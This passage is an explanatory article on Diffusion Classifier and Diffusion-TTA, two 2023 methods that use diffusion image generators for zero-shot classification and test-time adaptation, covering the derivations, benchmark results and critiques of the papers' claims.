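# Diffusion Classifier and Diffusion-TTA: Deepak Pathak and colleagues on recognising images with image generators

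## Background: two ways to recognise an image

Diffusion Classifier and Diffusion-TTA are methods from 2023 that use an image generator to recognise what a picture shows. In both, the generator is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion. Diffusion Classifier uses only the generator. It tries each possible label and picks the one that best helps the diffusion model separate the image from added noise. Diffusion-TTA (test-time adaptation) starts with an ordinary classifier and uses the generator's errors to adjust it on unlabelled test images. It can also adjust segmenters, which label every pixel, and depth predictors, which estimate how far away things are.

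Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) introduced Diffusion Classifier in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. The five authors, Alexander C. Li, Mihir Prabhudesai, Shivam Duggal, Ellis Brown and Deepak Pathak, all worked at Carnegie Mellon University. They released the paper in March 2023 and presented it that October at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Clark and Jaini released a paper on much the same idea, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also in March 2023. Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues (2023) introduced the second method in *Diffusion-TTA*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its authors are Prabhudesai, Tsung-Wei Ke, Li, Pathak and Katerina Fragkiadaki, and the first two share credit for the technical work.

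Pathak is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Robotics at Carnegie Mellon, according to a June university notice by Lindahl (2026). He is also co-founder and chief executive of Skild AI, which sells general-purpose control software for robots. Popa (2026) still gave him that title in September, in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*.

### Learning the label or learning the image

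Suppose a program has to tell Samoyeds from Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of each breed y given the photograph x. It labels the image in one pass. Because it is trained only to get the label right, it can ignore anything in the photograph that doesn't help distinguish the breeds.

A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead: how probable this photograph is among photographs of Samoyeds, and how probable it is among photographs of Great Pyrenees. Bayes' theorem then turns the probabilities round:

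$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The term p(y) is the prior, the probability of each breed before anyone looks at the photograph.

For example, suppose that 90% of Samoyed photographs and 15% of Great Pyrenees photographs show upright ears, and all we know about our photograph is that the dog's ears are upright. If the breeds are equally common, the probability of a Samoyed is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15), or about 86%. If only one dog in five is a Samoyed, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), or 60%. Li and colleagues use equal priors throughout, so the p(y) terms cancel and the chosen label is the one under which the image is most probable.

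The ear example is a simplification, because a real generative classifier needs a probability for the whole image, including background and lighting, under each candidate label. These probabilities are harder to learn than a boundary between two breeds. The classifier is also slower to use, because it has to check how well each label explains the image, one label at a time. Researchers call this approach analysis by synthesis.

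Generative classifiers go back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. The best known is naive Bayes, which treats the features of an input as independent of one another once the label is fixed. By the end of the twentieth century, most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers. The reason most people quoted came from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who had argued for solving the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first.

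Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested that preference by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both methods separate two classes with a linear boundary. Given unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best linear boundary, so naive Bayes can at most equal it. But naive Bayes only has to count how often each feature occurs with each label, and those frequencies can be estimated well from few examples. Ng and Jordan showed that, under some conditions on the data, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs may grow in proportion to the number of features. So naive Bayes could be more accurate on small training sets and less accurate on large ones. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative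 Classifiers"*, ran their own experiments and simulations and doubted that this pattern is so reliable, but neither paper gave people with very large labelled datasets much reason to choose a generative classifier.

Geoffrey Hinton argued that a network should learn the structure of images first and attach the labels afterwards. He reasoned that a label carries very little information, at most the logarithm of the number of classes, while an image carries a great deal. The position, size, shape and colour of a dog explain most of the pattern in its pixels, and some of these hidden causes also predict the label well. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, Hinton (2006) trained a network layer by layer on handwritten digits without using their labels, then fine-tuned it to classify them. Its error rate was about 1.12%, against 1.6% for the best published network trained with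 labels alone. Neither network had any built-in knowledge of image geometry.

That network ended up discriminative, but the same work also contains a more purely generative experiment, closer to what Li and colleagues would do with diffusion models. Hinton trained a second network to generate pairs of digit images and labels. To classify a new digit, the program paired it with each of the ten labels and chose the pair with the lowest "free energy", a score that is low when the network assigns the combination a high probability. It misclassified 1.25% of the test digits. Hinton remarked that a generative model seldom beats a good discriminative one at this job, and that a network that has to model the whole image uses capacity on details that don't help to tell a 4 from a 9.

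Digits on a plain background are much simpler than photographs. After the discriminative network AlexNet changed image recognition in 2012, nearly everyone trained classifiers to output labels directly. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) suggest in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that few people tried generative classifiers with deep networks because the generators of the time were too weak to model p(x|y). That seems right for photographs, where a poor model of the image gives poor probabilities for every label.

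By 2023 image generators had become far better, and Li and colleagues open their paper with Hinton's title. They observe that almost everyone was using the new models to make pictures, although a trained diffusion model can also estimate how well a picture fits a caption. Prabhudesai and colleagues accept that discriminative models still fit ordinary test data better, and argue for using both kinds together.

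### How a diffusion model learns

Training a diffusion model begins with clean images and adds noise to them. For an image x, the noisy version at timestep t is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise the same size as the image, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. The timestep t runs from 1 to 1000 and sets how much noise is added. The coefficient $\bar{\alpha}_t$ comes from a fixed schedule. Each step mixes in a small share of noise $\beta_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. It starts close to 1, where the image is almost intact, and falls towards 0, where the image is almost gone. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly, so training doesn't have to run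 through the steps before it.

A neural network, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. It also receives the timestep and a condition c, which is extra information about what the image shows. The condition is often a caption or the number of a class, but it can also be a map that labels each pixel or gives its depth. One round of training takes an image with its condition, draws a random timestep and random noise, mixes them by the formula above, and measures the noise-prediction error:

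$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

The error is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, summed over all entries. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large collection of images.

Predicting the noise ε amounts to predicting the image x, since the formula can be solved for x once $x_t$ and ε are known. The network can therefore generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at a time, until a picture that fits the condition is left.

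Diffusion Classifier and Diffusion-TTA, both from 2023, use the condition's effect on the model's error in predicting the noise. An image partly obscured by noise could have come from many different originals. The caption "a Samoyed" narrows down the possible originals, and with them the noise that could have been added. A condition that fits the image should therefore lower the error on average, and a wrong one should raise it.

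The papers mainly use two diffusion models. Stable Diffusion is conditioned on text and was trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. The Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, is conditioned on a class number and was trained only on the photographs in ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classification. Both are latent diffusion models, which compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers and add noise to that grid rather than to the pixels.

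Bayes' theorem requires p(x|c), however, which a diffusion model doesn't supply directly. Computing it exactly would require summing over every sequence of noisy images that could lead from pure noise to x, and there are far too many. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of the true probability. For most diffusion models, the ELBO can be estimated with the routine already used in training, which adds noise to an image, has the model predict that noise, and measures the error. A lower average error means a higher ELBO.

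Because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-probability, ranking labels by it can pick the wrong one. Suppose the true log-probability of an image is −100 under one label and −102 under another, so the first label should be chosen. If the bounds are −105 and −103, the second label ranks higher. This is mathematically possible, so whether the ELBO is good enough for classification has to be tested by experiment.

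### Distribution shift and the test sets

Most test scores come from images that resemble the training images, because both come from the same collection. Under distribution shift, the two sets differ systematically. Li, Kumar and Pathak distinguish two forms. In a domain shift, the test data come from a new source. For example, the training slides in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth, so staining habits that were informative in training may mislead the model. In a subpopulation shift, the source stays the same, but the mix of groups in the data matters. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, so a model that classifies hair as blond or not can do well by treating "man" as evidence against blond. Once this shortcut fits most of the examples, the model has little remaining error from which to learn about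 the hair itself, so it fails on the blond men.

The two 2023 papers mostly study distribution shift using datasets related to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's held-out images are the test without shift. ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. It contains new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

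ImageNet-A is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected unedited photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and kept those that a ResNet-50, a widely used discriminative network, got wrong. The set's difficulty therefore depends partly on one model's mistakes, which matters when comparing close relatives of that model with a different kind of classifier. ObjectNet has no such filter. Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, at odd angles and against varied backgrounds, so that a model could not rely on the usual view of a chair or the usual place for a frying pan. Li and colleagues use the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet.

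Other sets keep the object but change how the picture looks. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") holds depictions such as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys, again from 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes. Stylized ImageNet holds ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, which keeps the outlines but replaces the surface textures. *Diffusion-TTA* uses the abbreviation ImageNet-S for this set, not for ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-C holds copies of ImageNet's held-out images with digital damage, such as noise, fog, snow, reduced contrast or coarse pixels, at five levels of severity. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compare ImageNet-C with the other sets, they use its strongest level of Gaussian noise, the type of noise that a diffusion model learns to predict.

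## Diffusion Classifier: choosing the label that best explains the noise

Take the photograph of the large white dog again, this time with the 37 cat and dog breeds of the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset as possible labels. Diffusion Classifier turns each breed into a caption, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet", and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random timestep t and random noise ε.
2. Mix the noise into the photograph to get the noisy image $x_t$.
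3. For every caption, have Stable Diffusion predict the noise in $x_t$, and record the noise-prediction error.

After enough rounds, the program averages the errors for each caption and returns the breed whose caption has the lowest average. It does no training and generates no pictures. With DiT, the only change is that class numbers replace captions.

### From Bayes' theorem to an average error

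Li and colleagues derive this rule from Bayes' theorem with equal priors. Their first approximation is to use the ELBO in place of log p(x|c), which a diffusion model can't supply. Written out for a diffusion model, the ELBO is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{1000} w_t\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2-\log p_\theta(x\mid x_1,c)\right]+C$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ means an average over random noise. The weights $w_t$ follow from the noise schedule, and C is the same for every label, so it can't affect the choice. The term $\log p_\theta(x \mid x_1, c)$ concerns the last step, from the least noisy image back to the clean one. Li and colleagues drop it because it is typically small and there are 999 other terms. They also set every weight to 1, which leaves

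$$-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\right]+C$$

Since no program can average over all possible noise, the last approximation is to use a limited number of random draws.

Dropping the weights is the riskiest of these steps. Developers of diffusion models had already done this in training because it made the generated pictures look better, but that is no reason to expect better classification. DiT allows a direct test because its training uses equal weights for predicting the noise and the exact bound for estimating how uncertain each denoising step is. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, classification is 77.5% accurate with equal weights and 71.6% accurate with the exact bound. At 512 pixels, the figures are 79.1% and 74.0%.

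So the score closer to the ELBO makes the worse classifier. The derivation explains why a lower error should indicate a better label, but not why the equally weighted average works best. A plausible reason is that the network learned to predict noise under equal weights and is most reliable when scored the same way.

In their paper on the same idea, Clark and Jaini chose the weights differently. They measured the error in the predicted image instead of the predicted noise; the two errors differ only by a factor at each timestep. They first learned weights from labelled images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They then picked a simple curve of similar shape, exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 to 1, and used it on every dataset.

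### Testing every label on the same noise

The error depends far more on the noise than on the caption. Suppose the photograph shows a Great Pyrenees. To use invented numbers, the error on one draw of noise might be 0.150 for "Samoyed" and 0.148 for "Great Pyrenees". On another, harder draw, the errors might be 0.210 and 0.207. The correct label has the lower error both times, by an average of 0.0025.

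If the program tested "Samoyed" only on the first draw and "Great Pyrenees" only on the second, the errors would be 0.150 and 0.207, and it would wrongly choose "Samoyed". The gap of 0.057 is more than twenty times the real difference.

Diffusion Classifier therefore uses one set of timesteps and noise for all labels. Statisticians do the same in a paired test, and the gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference between two errors A and B:

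$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

When both labels are tested with the same noise, their errors rise and fall together, so their large covariance cancels most of the variance in the difference between them. Li and colleagues write that without shared noise, even thousands of draws can't reliably separate the labels. Clark and Jaini arrived at the same technique and found it cut the number of evaluations roughly a hundredfold on CIFAR-100.

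Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, found that even when all the labels share the same noise, accuracy still varies with which noise the program draws. They use a few labelled images to learn noise that works well, which makes the results more stable.

### Timesteps and cost

Some amounts of noise are more useful than others. With very little noise, the network can recover the image whatever the caption is, and with too much, hardly any of the image is left to compare with the caption. When Li and colleagues used a single timestep on the Pets dataset, accuracy was highest near the middle of the range, at about t = 500.

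Pathak and colleagues tried spending all the draws in a narrow range of timesteps, but extra draws improved accuracy less than when the timesteps were spread evenly from 1 to 1000. They guess that a narrow range biases the estimate of the ELBO. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) revisits the idea with a variant that averages only over a window of timesteps chosen for each class.

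The larger practical problem is the number of labels. ImageNet has 1,000, and testing each one on 1,000 draws would take 1,000,000 passes through the network for one photograph. Li and colleagues therefore eliminate labels in stages. They test all 1,000 labels on 50 draws and keep the 500 with the lowest average error. They then raise the total to 100 draws for those 500, 500 draws for the best 50, and 1,000 draws for the best 10. This reduces the total to 100,000 passes, but one ImageNet image still takes about 1,000 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 18 seconds for a Pets image. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,000 ImageNet images in the zero-shot experiment would take one card 23 days.

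Clark and Jaini replace the hand-picked stages with a statistical test that drops a label once it is very unlikely to be the best match. On CIFAR-100 this cuts computation by a further factor of eight to ten. Their method still needs tens of evaluations per label, and they say it isn't a practical classifier.

A faster model can also narrow down the labels first. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a small discriminative model to pick 20 candidate labels and Stable Diffusion only to choose among those. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 1,000 to 150 seconds and raised accuracy slightly, from 61.4% to 62.6%. They left this hybrid out of their main results because its accuracy would partly reflect the discriminative model. They also suggest using gradients to search for the best condition, which could avoid testing every label. Diffusion-TTA uses gradients of the same error for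 a different purpose.

Classifying an image this way still takes computation for every label. *BiGain* (2026) reduces the computation needed for both generation and classification by compressing the data inside the diffusion network, but it still relies on the staged elimination from 2023.

### Zero-shot results

In zero-shot classification, a model sorts images into a dataset's categories without training on that dataset's labelled examples. The usual tool is CLIP, a discriminative model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers, and is trained to give matching images and captions similar lists. To classify an image, it computes the image's list once and picks the caption with the closest list, which takes a fraction of a second.

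Li and colleagues compare Diffusion Classifier with a small ResNet-50 CLIP model and with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much larger open-source version. They also test two other ways of getting labels out of Stable Diffusion. One generates pictures for each class name and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The other trains a classifier on the diffusion network's internal activations, using the dataset's labelled training images, so it isn't zero-shot. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

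| Dataset | Generated pictures | Features with labels | Diffusion Classifier | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 12.6 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.3 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| Aircraft | 9.4 | 35.2 | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |
| Pets | 31.3 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Flowers | 22.1 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| STL-10 | 38.0 | 87.2 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
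| ImageNet | 18.9 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 5.2 | 10.2 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 69.2 |

Diffusion Classifier is far more accurate than the classifier trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. It also beats the classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's features on six of the eight datasets, despite using no labels. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, it scores four times as high as the classifier trained on features.

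The paper calls Diffusion Classifier competitive with CLIP, which is generous. The method beats the small CLIP model on seven of the eight datasets, often narrowly, but loses to OpenCLIP on all eight, by 15 points on ImageNet and 26 on ObjectNet. It is also not purely generative, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, the part that turns captions into numbers. Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.1 lowers ImageNet accuracy to 58.4%, level with the small CLIP model, and the reason is unclear.

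Li and colleagues attribute some of the gap to training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 kept only images of at least 512 × 512 pixels that automatic filters rated as attractive and safe for work. Few of the test images in five of the datasets would pass: 3.4% for ImageNet, 0.9% for Pets, and none for CIFAR-10, Flowers and STL-10. In the text, Li and colleagues also list ObjectNet among the datasets where almost no images would pass, but their table gives 20.2%.

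They conclude from this that many of the test sets are completely outside the training distribution, which seems too strong. Most Pets and ImageNet images fail only because they are small, and the training data could easily contain larger photographs of the same breeds. Diffusion Classifier does worst on Aircraft, where 94.4% of the images pass.

Some mistakes come from what the generator never learned. Stable Diffusion draws nearly the same cat for "Birman" and "Ragdoll", and Diffusion Classifier was only 45% accurate on these two breeds. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 175 pictures of them, accuracy on the pair rose to 85%.

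They also call the method "hyperparameter-free", meaning that it has no settings to tune. That description fits the derivation better than the experiments, because for each dataset they chose between the squared error, which follows from the derivation, and the absolute error, which doesn't. On CIFAR-10 the squared error gives 84.4% and the absolute error 88.4% (listed as 88.5% in the main results). The absolute error also does better on Pets and Flowers, and worse on Food-101, Aircraft, ImageNet and ObjectNet. The table above gives the better figure for each dataset. Finding out which error works better requires labelled images, so those results aren't strictly zero-shot. With squared error throughout, Flowers falls from 66.3% to 62.2%, and the method beats the small CLIP model on six datasets instead of seven. The ImageNet result stays the same.

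With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Clark and Jaini reached 61.9% on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for Li and colleagues using the same version. Clark and Jaini attribute the gain to their timestep weights and better pruning. They also tested Imagen, Google's unreleased image generator, which has a stronger text encoder. Li and colleagues had predicted that such a model would classify better. Imagen scored 62.7% on images of only 64 × 64 pixels. A large CLIP model scored 63.4% on the same shrunken images and 75.1% at its normal resolution.

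### Does the generator understand word order?

CLIP is known to be bad at telling apart captions that use the same words in a different order. The Winoground benchmark tests this with pairs of images and captions, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model scores a point only if it prefers the right caption for both images, so guessing earns 25%, while people score 89.5%.

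On Winoground, Li and colleagues report 38.5% for Diffusion Classifier, 33.0% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and 28.2% for a large CLIP model. They argue that the gain must come from the way the diffusion model connects words to parts of the image, since Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP share a text encoder. This is plausible because CLIP compresses the whole caption and the whole image separately before comparing them, while Stable Diffusion can relate individual words to individual regions. But the lead over OpenCLIP is 22 examples out of only 400. When the captions differ only in a relation, such as who sits and who stands, Diffusion Classifier gets 29.2%, not far above chance.

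Clark and Jaini found similar signs in computer-drawn scenes with two objects. Given two captions with the objects' colours swapped, Imagen picked the right one every time and Stable Diffusion 85% of the time, while CLIP was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the captions swapped the objects' positions instead, Stable Diffusion was also close to 50%.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, with three versions of Stable Diffusion, five CLIP models and 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. On Winoground, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 36% and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 34%, so most of the original lead disappeared. Their test used 30 timesteps, while Li and colleagues used 1,000, which may explain some of the difference.

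On the other benchmarks, diffusion classifiers did better than CLIP at judging the position of objects, about equally well on the more complex attribute tasks, and worse at recognising and counting objects. On VisMin, a benchmark of image pairs that differ in one small respect, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 44% on spatial relations, while no CLIP model scored more than 9%. On VisMin's counting task, the best diffusion classifier scored 39% and OpenCLIP scored 65%.

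Although Stable Diffusion 3 is the best of the three models at drawing complex scenes, its average score as a classifier was lower than its predecessors'. To find out why, Jeong and colleagues tested the models on generated pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 identified the two objects in a scene 98% of the time when it had generated the picture itself, but only about 60% of the time when an older version had, because its ability to recognise them didn't carry over to pictures in another style.

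Much of the loss came from weighting all timesteps equally. When Jeong and colleagues learned the weights from 5% of a benchmark's images, with another 5% for validation, Stable Diffusion 3's score on matching colours to shapes rose from 63% to 98%. The older versions gained much less. No single weighting curve suited every case. With Stable Diffusion 3, Clark and Jaini's exp(−7t) did worse than equal weights on eight of nine tasks. The large gains therefore require labelled examples of the task, which means the method is no longer zero-shot.

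### Large regions count for more

Another weakness of Diffusion Classifier is that it adds up errors from every part of the image, so a wide background can outweigh a small object. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* by comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. On photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, changing the texture of the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%.

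Size had a similar effect in scenes with several objects. Fathi and colleagues paired each correct caption with one that named a wrong object. When the wrong word replaced the name of the largest object, the diffusion classifier rejected the false caption 95% of the time. When it replaced the name of a smaller object, the classifier rejected the caption 59% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP. Clark and Jaini had noticed something like this in Imagen, which often gave an object the colour of a larger one beside it.

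The same experiments partly support the claim about connecting words to objects. When shown two fruits and asked for the colour of one, the diffusion classifier wrongly named the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. On materials, however, the diffusion classifier was right only 8% of the time and OpenCLIP 26%, contrary to the paper's claim that the diffusion classifier has an advantage in every category.

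## Diffusion-TTA: correcting a classifier with a generator's feedback

Prabhudesai and colleagues use a classifier's output as the diffusion model's condition, rather than testing every label in turn as Diffusion Classifier does. They then adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the noise-prediction error, without using the true label.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the large white dog is a Great Pyrenees, but a classifier that chooses between two breeds gives Samoyed a probability of 0.6 and Great Pyrenees 0.4, so y = (0.6, 0.4). Diffusion-TTA mixes the two labels in these proportions. The diffusion model represents each label j as an embedding $\ell_j$, a list of numbers. The condition is the average of these lists, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

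$$c=\sum_j y_j\,\ell_j=0.6\,\ell_1+0.4\,\ell_2$$

The program adds noise to the photograph, has the diffusion model predict that noise under the condition c, and measures the error L. Every step from the classifier's weights to this error is differentiable, so backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, can compute how a small change in any weight would change the error.

Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the error changes as label j's share of the mixture grows, with $g_1 = 1$ for Samoyed and $g_2 = -1$ for Great Pyrenees. More Samoyed in the mixture raises the error, and more Great Pyrenees lowers it. The classifier computes its probabilities from two raw scores, called logits, using the softmax function, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. For the Samoyed logit $z_1$, the gradient is

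$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}=y_1\Big(g_1-\sum_k y_k\,g_k\Big)=0.6\times(1-0.2)=0.48$$

The gradient for the Great Pyrenees logit is −0.48. A step of 0.5 against the gradient lowers the first logit by 0.24 and raises the second by 0.24, which changes the probabilities to about (0.48, 0.52). The classifier's top prediction is now Great Pyrenees. The real method carries the gradient back past the logits and updates the weights that produce them.

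A single draw of noise gives an unreliable gradient. With one draw per update, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, fell from 22.7% to 19.8% on ImageNet-A, but with 180 random timesteps it rose to 24.5%. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore average over 180 pairs of timestep and noise for each update. They make five updates per image, which takes about 55 seconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. The time doesn't depend on the number of labels, so Diffusion-TTA is faster than Diffusion Classifier when there are many labels and slower when there are few.

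The same method works for outputs other than a single label. A segmenter gives each pixel its own probabilities, so the condition becomes a map with a mixed embedding at every pixel. A depth predictor already outputs a map of distances, which can be used as the condition unchanged. Diffusion Classifier's label search would be infeasible for such maps, since even two pixels have 22,500 possible labellings when there are 150 categories.

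### Other ways to adapt without labels

Earlier methods of test-time adaptation used other substitutes for the missing label. TENT makes the classifier more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the labels. It adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

CoTTA keeps two copies of the classifier, a teacher and a student. It averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of each image and trains the student to match the average. It also resets some of the student's weights, chosen at random, to their original values to limit how far the student drifts.

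TENT and CoTTA both learn from the classifier's own predictions. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), such methods can reinforce mistakes, and minimising entropy can make a classifier collapse under a severe shift.

TTT-MAE learns from the image instead. Its developers trained a network both to classify images and to fill in missing patches, and at test time the network continues to train only on filling in patches. The classifier therefore needs special training from the start, and getting better at filling in patches does not necessarily improve its labels. Diffusion-TTA works with existing classifiers and generators, and its error depends directly on the predicted label because the generator is conditioned on that label.

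### Adapting to one image at a time

In single-sample adaptation, the program restores the original weights before each new image. Prabhudesai and colleagues used DiT as the generator and updated its weights along with the classifier's. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adaptation for ConvNeXt-Tiny, ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) and ViT-B/32 (a transformer).

| Test set | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
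|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5 → 77.2 | 75.7 → 77.6 | 81.9 → 83.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.1 → 63.8 | 61.0 → 64.4 | 70.9 → 71.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.4 → 6.1 | 9.0 → 11.2 | 22.7 → 25.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.6 → 39.7 | 45.2 → 46.5 | 47.8 → 49.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.7 → 12.3 | 15.8 → 21.3 | 20.2 → 22.6 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 2.6 → 4.5 | 39.5 → 41.4 | 16.4 → 21.0 |

All 18 figures rise, but the largest gain is for ResNet-18 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where there is no distribution shift to correct. On the harder sets, the adapted classifiers still get most images wrong.

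TENT and CoTTA don't work on single images, so Prabhudesai and colleagues ran them online, carrying the updates forward. Despite this advantage, both did worse than Diffusion-TTA in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was ResNet-18 on Gaussian noise, where TENT reached 12.1%, CoTTA 11.7% and Diffusion-TTA 4.5%.

The comparison with TTT-MAE is less clear. TTT-MAE, which uses a much larger network, improved accuracy more than Diffusion-TTA did with ConvNeXt-Tiny on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, Stylized ImageNet and Gaussian noise, although it started from a lower accuracy on the first three. Its final accuracy was higher on Gaussian noise, at 27.5% against 21.0%, and slightly higher on ImageNetV2.

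Most of these results come from small samples. Prabhudesai and colleagues used all of ImageNet-A but only three images per class from the other sets, or 3,000 images for ImageNet and 600 for ImageNet-R. ViT-B/32's gain of 1.3 points on ImageNet-R means it classified about eight more images correctly.

The gains for CLIP are smaller still. The generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its weights frozen, and the method trained only small add-on matrices inside CLIP. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and by 0.7 points for the largest, ViT-L/14. Prabhudesai and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but ViT-L/14 stayed at 93.1% on Food-101, and the middle model, ViT-B/16, fell from 69.4% to 69.0% on CIFAR-100. With five images per class, ViT-L/14's gain amounts to two more images classified correctly on Flowers and about one more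 on Pets.

For segmentation, they adapted SegFormer on ADE20K, a set of scenes with every pixel labelled by category. The share of correct pixels stayed at 66.1% on clean images and rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points on six kinds of damaged images. For depth, they used DenseDepth on indoor scenes and scored the depth maps by their structural similarity to the true ones. Adaptation raised the score from 79.1 to 82.1 under Gaussian noise and from 81.6 to 84.4 under fog, but left it at 77.4 under reduced contrast.

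### Carrying the updates forward

Diffusion-TTA does much better in online adaptation, where the classifier starts each image with the weights it had after adapting to the previous one. The next table shows accuracy averaged over five types of damage from ImageNet-C: Gaussian noise, fog, pixelation, snow and reduced contrast. Each classifier adapted to one type at a time.

| Classifier | Unadapted | TENT | CoTTA | Diffusion-TTA |
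|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.2 | 21.5 | 28.0 | 58.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 40.2 | 46.5 | 20.3 | 63.0 |

ConvNeXt-Large gains 22.8 points on average, and ConvNeXt-Tiny gains 27. Much of this comes from carrying the updates forward from image to image. On Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt-Tiny rises from 16.4% to 21.0% when it adapts to each image separately, and to 47.4% when it adapts online. Every image is damaged in the same way, so what the two networks learn from one presumably helps with the next.

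In the same test, TTT-MAE raised its own network's accuracy from 29.1% to 44.2%. ConvNeXt-Tiny with Diffusion-TTA did better than TTT-MAE on all five types of damage, although it has only 28.5 million parameters and TTT-MAE's network has 392 million.

Diffusion-TTA's advantage over methods that need less compute is smallest with ResNet-50. On images with the contrast corruption, Diffusion-TTA lowers the classifier's accuracy from 3.6% to 2.7%, while TENT raises it to 12.0%. On images with the fog corruption, the two methods tie at 43.2%.

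### Does the classifier merely copy the generator?

Diffusion-TTA minimises only the diffusion model's error. If it could do this perfectly, the classifier would presumably give whichever label produces the lowest error, and Diffusion-TTA would be an indirect version of Diffusion Classifier.

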